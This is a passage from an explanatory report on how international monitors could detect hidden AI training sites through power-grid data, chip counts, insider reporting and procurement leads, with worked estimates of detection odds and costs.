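Most businesses use more electricity by day than by night, while a data center's use is nearly constant. Utilities could search their records for large, steady loads with no obvious explanation. A steady 10-megawatt load is easy for a utility to see, but it could also belong to a paper mill, a chip factory, a chemical plant or a large hospital. Telephone exchanges, cold stores and supermarkets have steady loads of around 1 megawatt. A 0.1-megawatt data center would be one of millions of similar customers in the United States alone.

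National electricity totals would not reveal even a large site. Suppose a country uses an average of 50,000 megawatts and loses 6 percent, or 3,000 megawatts, in its power lines. The reference project's 210 megawatts would be 7 percent of the losses, and monitors are unlikely to know the losses that precisely. In a district that used 500 megawatts, the project would be 42 percent of the load. Monitors therefore need readings from individual substations, which states may regard as too sensitive to share. A government that owns the grid company could also alter the readings.

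A site with its own power plant doesn't appear in grid data. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a fairly simple way to avoid grid monitoring at any scale, and warn that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power could make it look ordinary. But generating power on site would make other traces stronger. A gas plant with 40 percent efficiency would have to burn 525 megawatts of fuel to deliver 210 megawatts of electricity, so the site would release two and a half times as much heat as the data center alone. It would also need a pipeline or constant fuel deliveries.

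### Counting the chips

Monitors can also start from the number of chips made and work out how many are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, which cover 20.2 million advanced AI chips.

| Group | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, but not to a particular company | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 million | 17% |

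They think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this figure, which is a judgment rather than a count, as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The limit is weaker than it looks, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell monitors where it is. The data centers that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15 percent of the chips, or about 3 million, although its search covered only large sites. A company could also help its government by reporting chips at one site and running them at another. Monitors would have to see the chips themselves, not just the sales records, before subtracting them from the total.

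The count would also have to be very accurate. The reference project's 100,000 chips are 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million, so a 1 percent error could hide two such projects. As with transformers, monitors would need to match individual serial numbers instead of comparing totals.

### Whether to track chips or data centers

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that monitors should concentrate on chips. They make three arguments:

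1. Monitors can't reliably find the data centers that matter, because a state could divide its chips among many small sites. Liquid cooling might give some of these away, but some powerful chips work with air cooling, and a state could probably disguise the difference.
2. Chips are closer to what the agreement regulates. Inspectors who visit a data center will end up asking whether it has AI chips and what they are doing, and most data centers have none.
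3. Few companies make the chips. Monitors could watch fewer than 20 chip factories, whereas there are hundreds or thousands of data centers above 5 megawatts.

The third argument is the most convincing, but it applies mainly to chips that manufacturers have yet to make. It also depends on every country with advanced chip factories admitting inspectors. If one refused, the others would have to estimate its output.

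The first argument depends on the state splitting its project across small sites. In a single building, the reference project would be far above the 10-megawatt threshold. Looking for data centers would therefore still be worthwhile, if only because it would force a state to accept the extra staff and slower training that come with splitting the project.

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, with more emphasis on chips. They think focusing on data centers may be enough to regulate companies within one country, but not to check on a government determined to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits on computing get lower, so success depends on it. They don't conclude that research should concentrate on this search, because progress may be harder than on tracking chips.

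Monitors can also use the results of each approach to improve the other. If chip records show that 100,000 chips are missing, monitors know to look for about 150 megawatts of computing equipment, in one place or several. If only 2,000 are missing, a national search for large cooling plants would waste money. The serial numbers of chips found at a hidden site would in turn show which sales records were false.

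### Insiders

Staff can reveal a site of any size, and what they know does not depend on how the state bought its equipment. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to learn from them:

- **Whistleblower programs** would let employees report violations anonymously, perhaps for a reward. Employees could also see some of what their employer had declared, so that they would recognize a false statement.
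- **Interviews** might reveal a violation unintentionally, because a group of people who have agreed on a false story may struggle to keep it consistent.
- **National intelligence agencies** can recruit sources and intercept communications without the state's consent.

The first two need little new technology, so an agreement could start using them quickly. But they work best if inspectors can meet employees regularly and in person, which the state can prevent. Intelligence agencies don't have this problem, but their evidence is harder to share, and smaller countries would have to rely on the agencies of larger ones.

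Developing a large AI model has usually involved hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know, so a government would probably use a small, vetted group and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues point out that AI could also do some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could leak the secret. A hidden site would still need builders, electricians and guards.

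### Following up a weak lead

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep a distributed training operation secret from a combination of detection methods. The conclusion is plausible if the methods fail for different reasons. Four independent methods that each had a 40 percent chance of finding a site would together find it 87 percent of the time. But a remote site with its own power plant and a small, loyal staff could defeat several methods at once, so the chance of finding it would be lower. MIRI is also promoting its own proposed agreement, which gives it a reason to be optimistic.

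Monitors can improve these odds by using procurement records to decide where to look. In the earlier example, a large economy had 50 innocent orders a year for substation transformers that matched no known site, and an average of 0.8 orders from a hidden project. Suppose monitors first examine photographs of each delivery site, and correctly clear 90 percent of the innocent orders but wrongly clear 10 percent of the hidden ones. They then ask the utility about the remaining sites. Using its records, they correctly clear 80 percent of the remaining innocent orders but wrongly clear 20 percent of the remaining hidden ones.

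| Stage | Innocent orders left | Hidden orders left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that match no known site | 50 | 0.8 |
| After photographs | 5 | 0.72 |
| After utility records | 1 | 0.58 |

If monitors inspected only the sites left after all the checks, they would make three visits every two years and find a hidden data center on more than a third of them. An order that is almost worthless as evidence by itself could therefore lead to a well-justified inspection. However, the chance of catching the project would fall from 80 to 58 percent, because each check wrongly clears some hidden sites.

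The second check also takes time, because a utility's meter shows an unusual load only once the site is running. Under the strictest training cap, the reference project would then need just a few hours to break the agreement. Monitors would do better to inspect after the photographs, without waiting for the meter readings. They would make about six visits a year, one in eight of which would find a hidden site, and they could do so before anyone had switched on the chips. The long wait for substation transformers helps, because a manufacturer could report the delivery address a year or more before the unit arrived.

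A lead also makes satellite images affordable. FAS gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering a country of 10 million square kilometers once would cost at least $150 million. A recent high-resolution image of one site costs up to several thousand dollars. At $3,000 per image, monitors could photograph all 50 unexplained delivery sites every month for $1.8 million a year.

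Other purchases can also provide weak leads. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post that borrows its name from anti-money-laundering checks, mentions a tool for searching Ukraine's public procurement website to estimate the country's computing capacity. Such an estimate can't locate a secret site, but monitors could use a cluster of unexplained purchases in one region to decide which substations to ask about, which archived photographs to examine and which contractors to interview.
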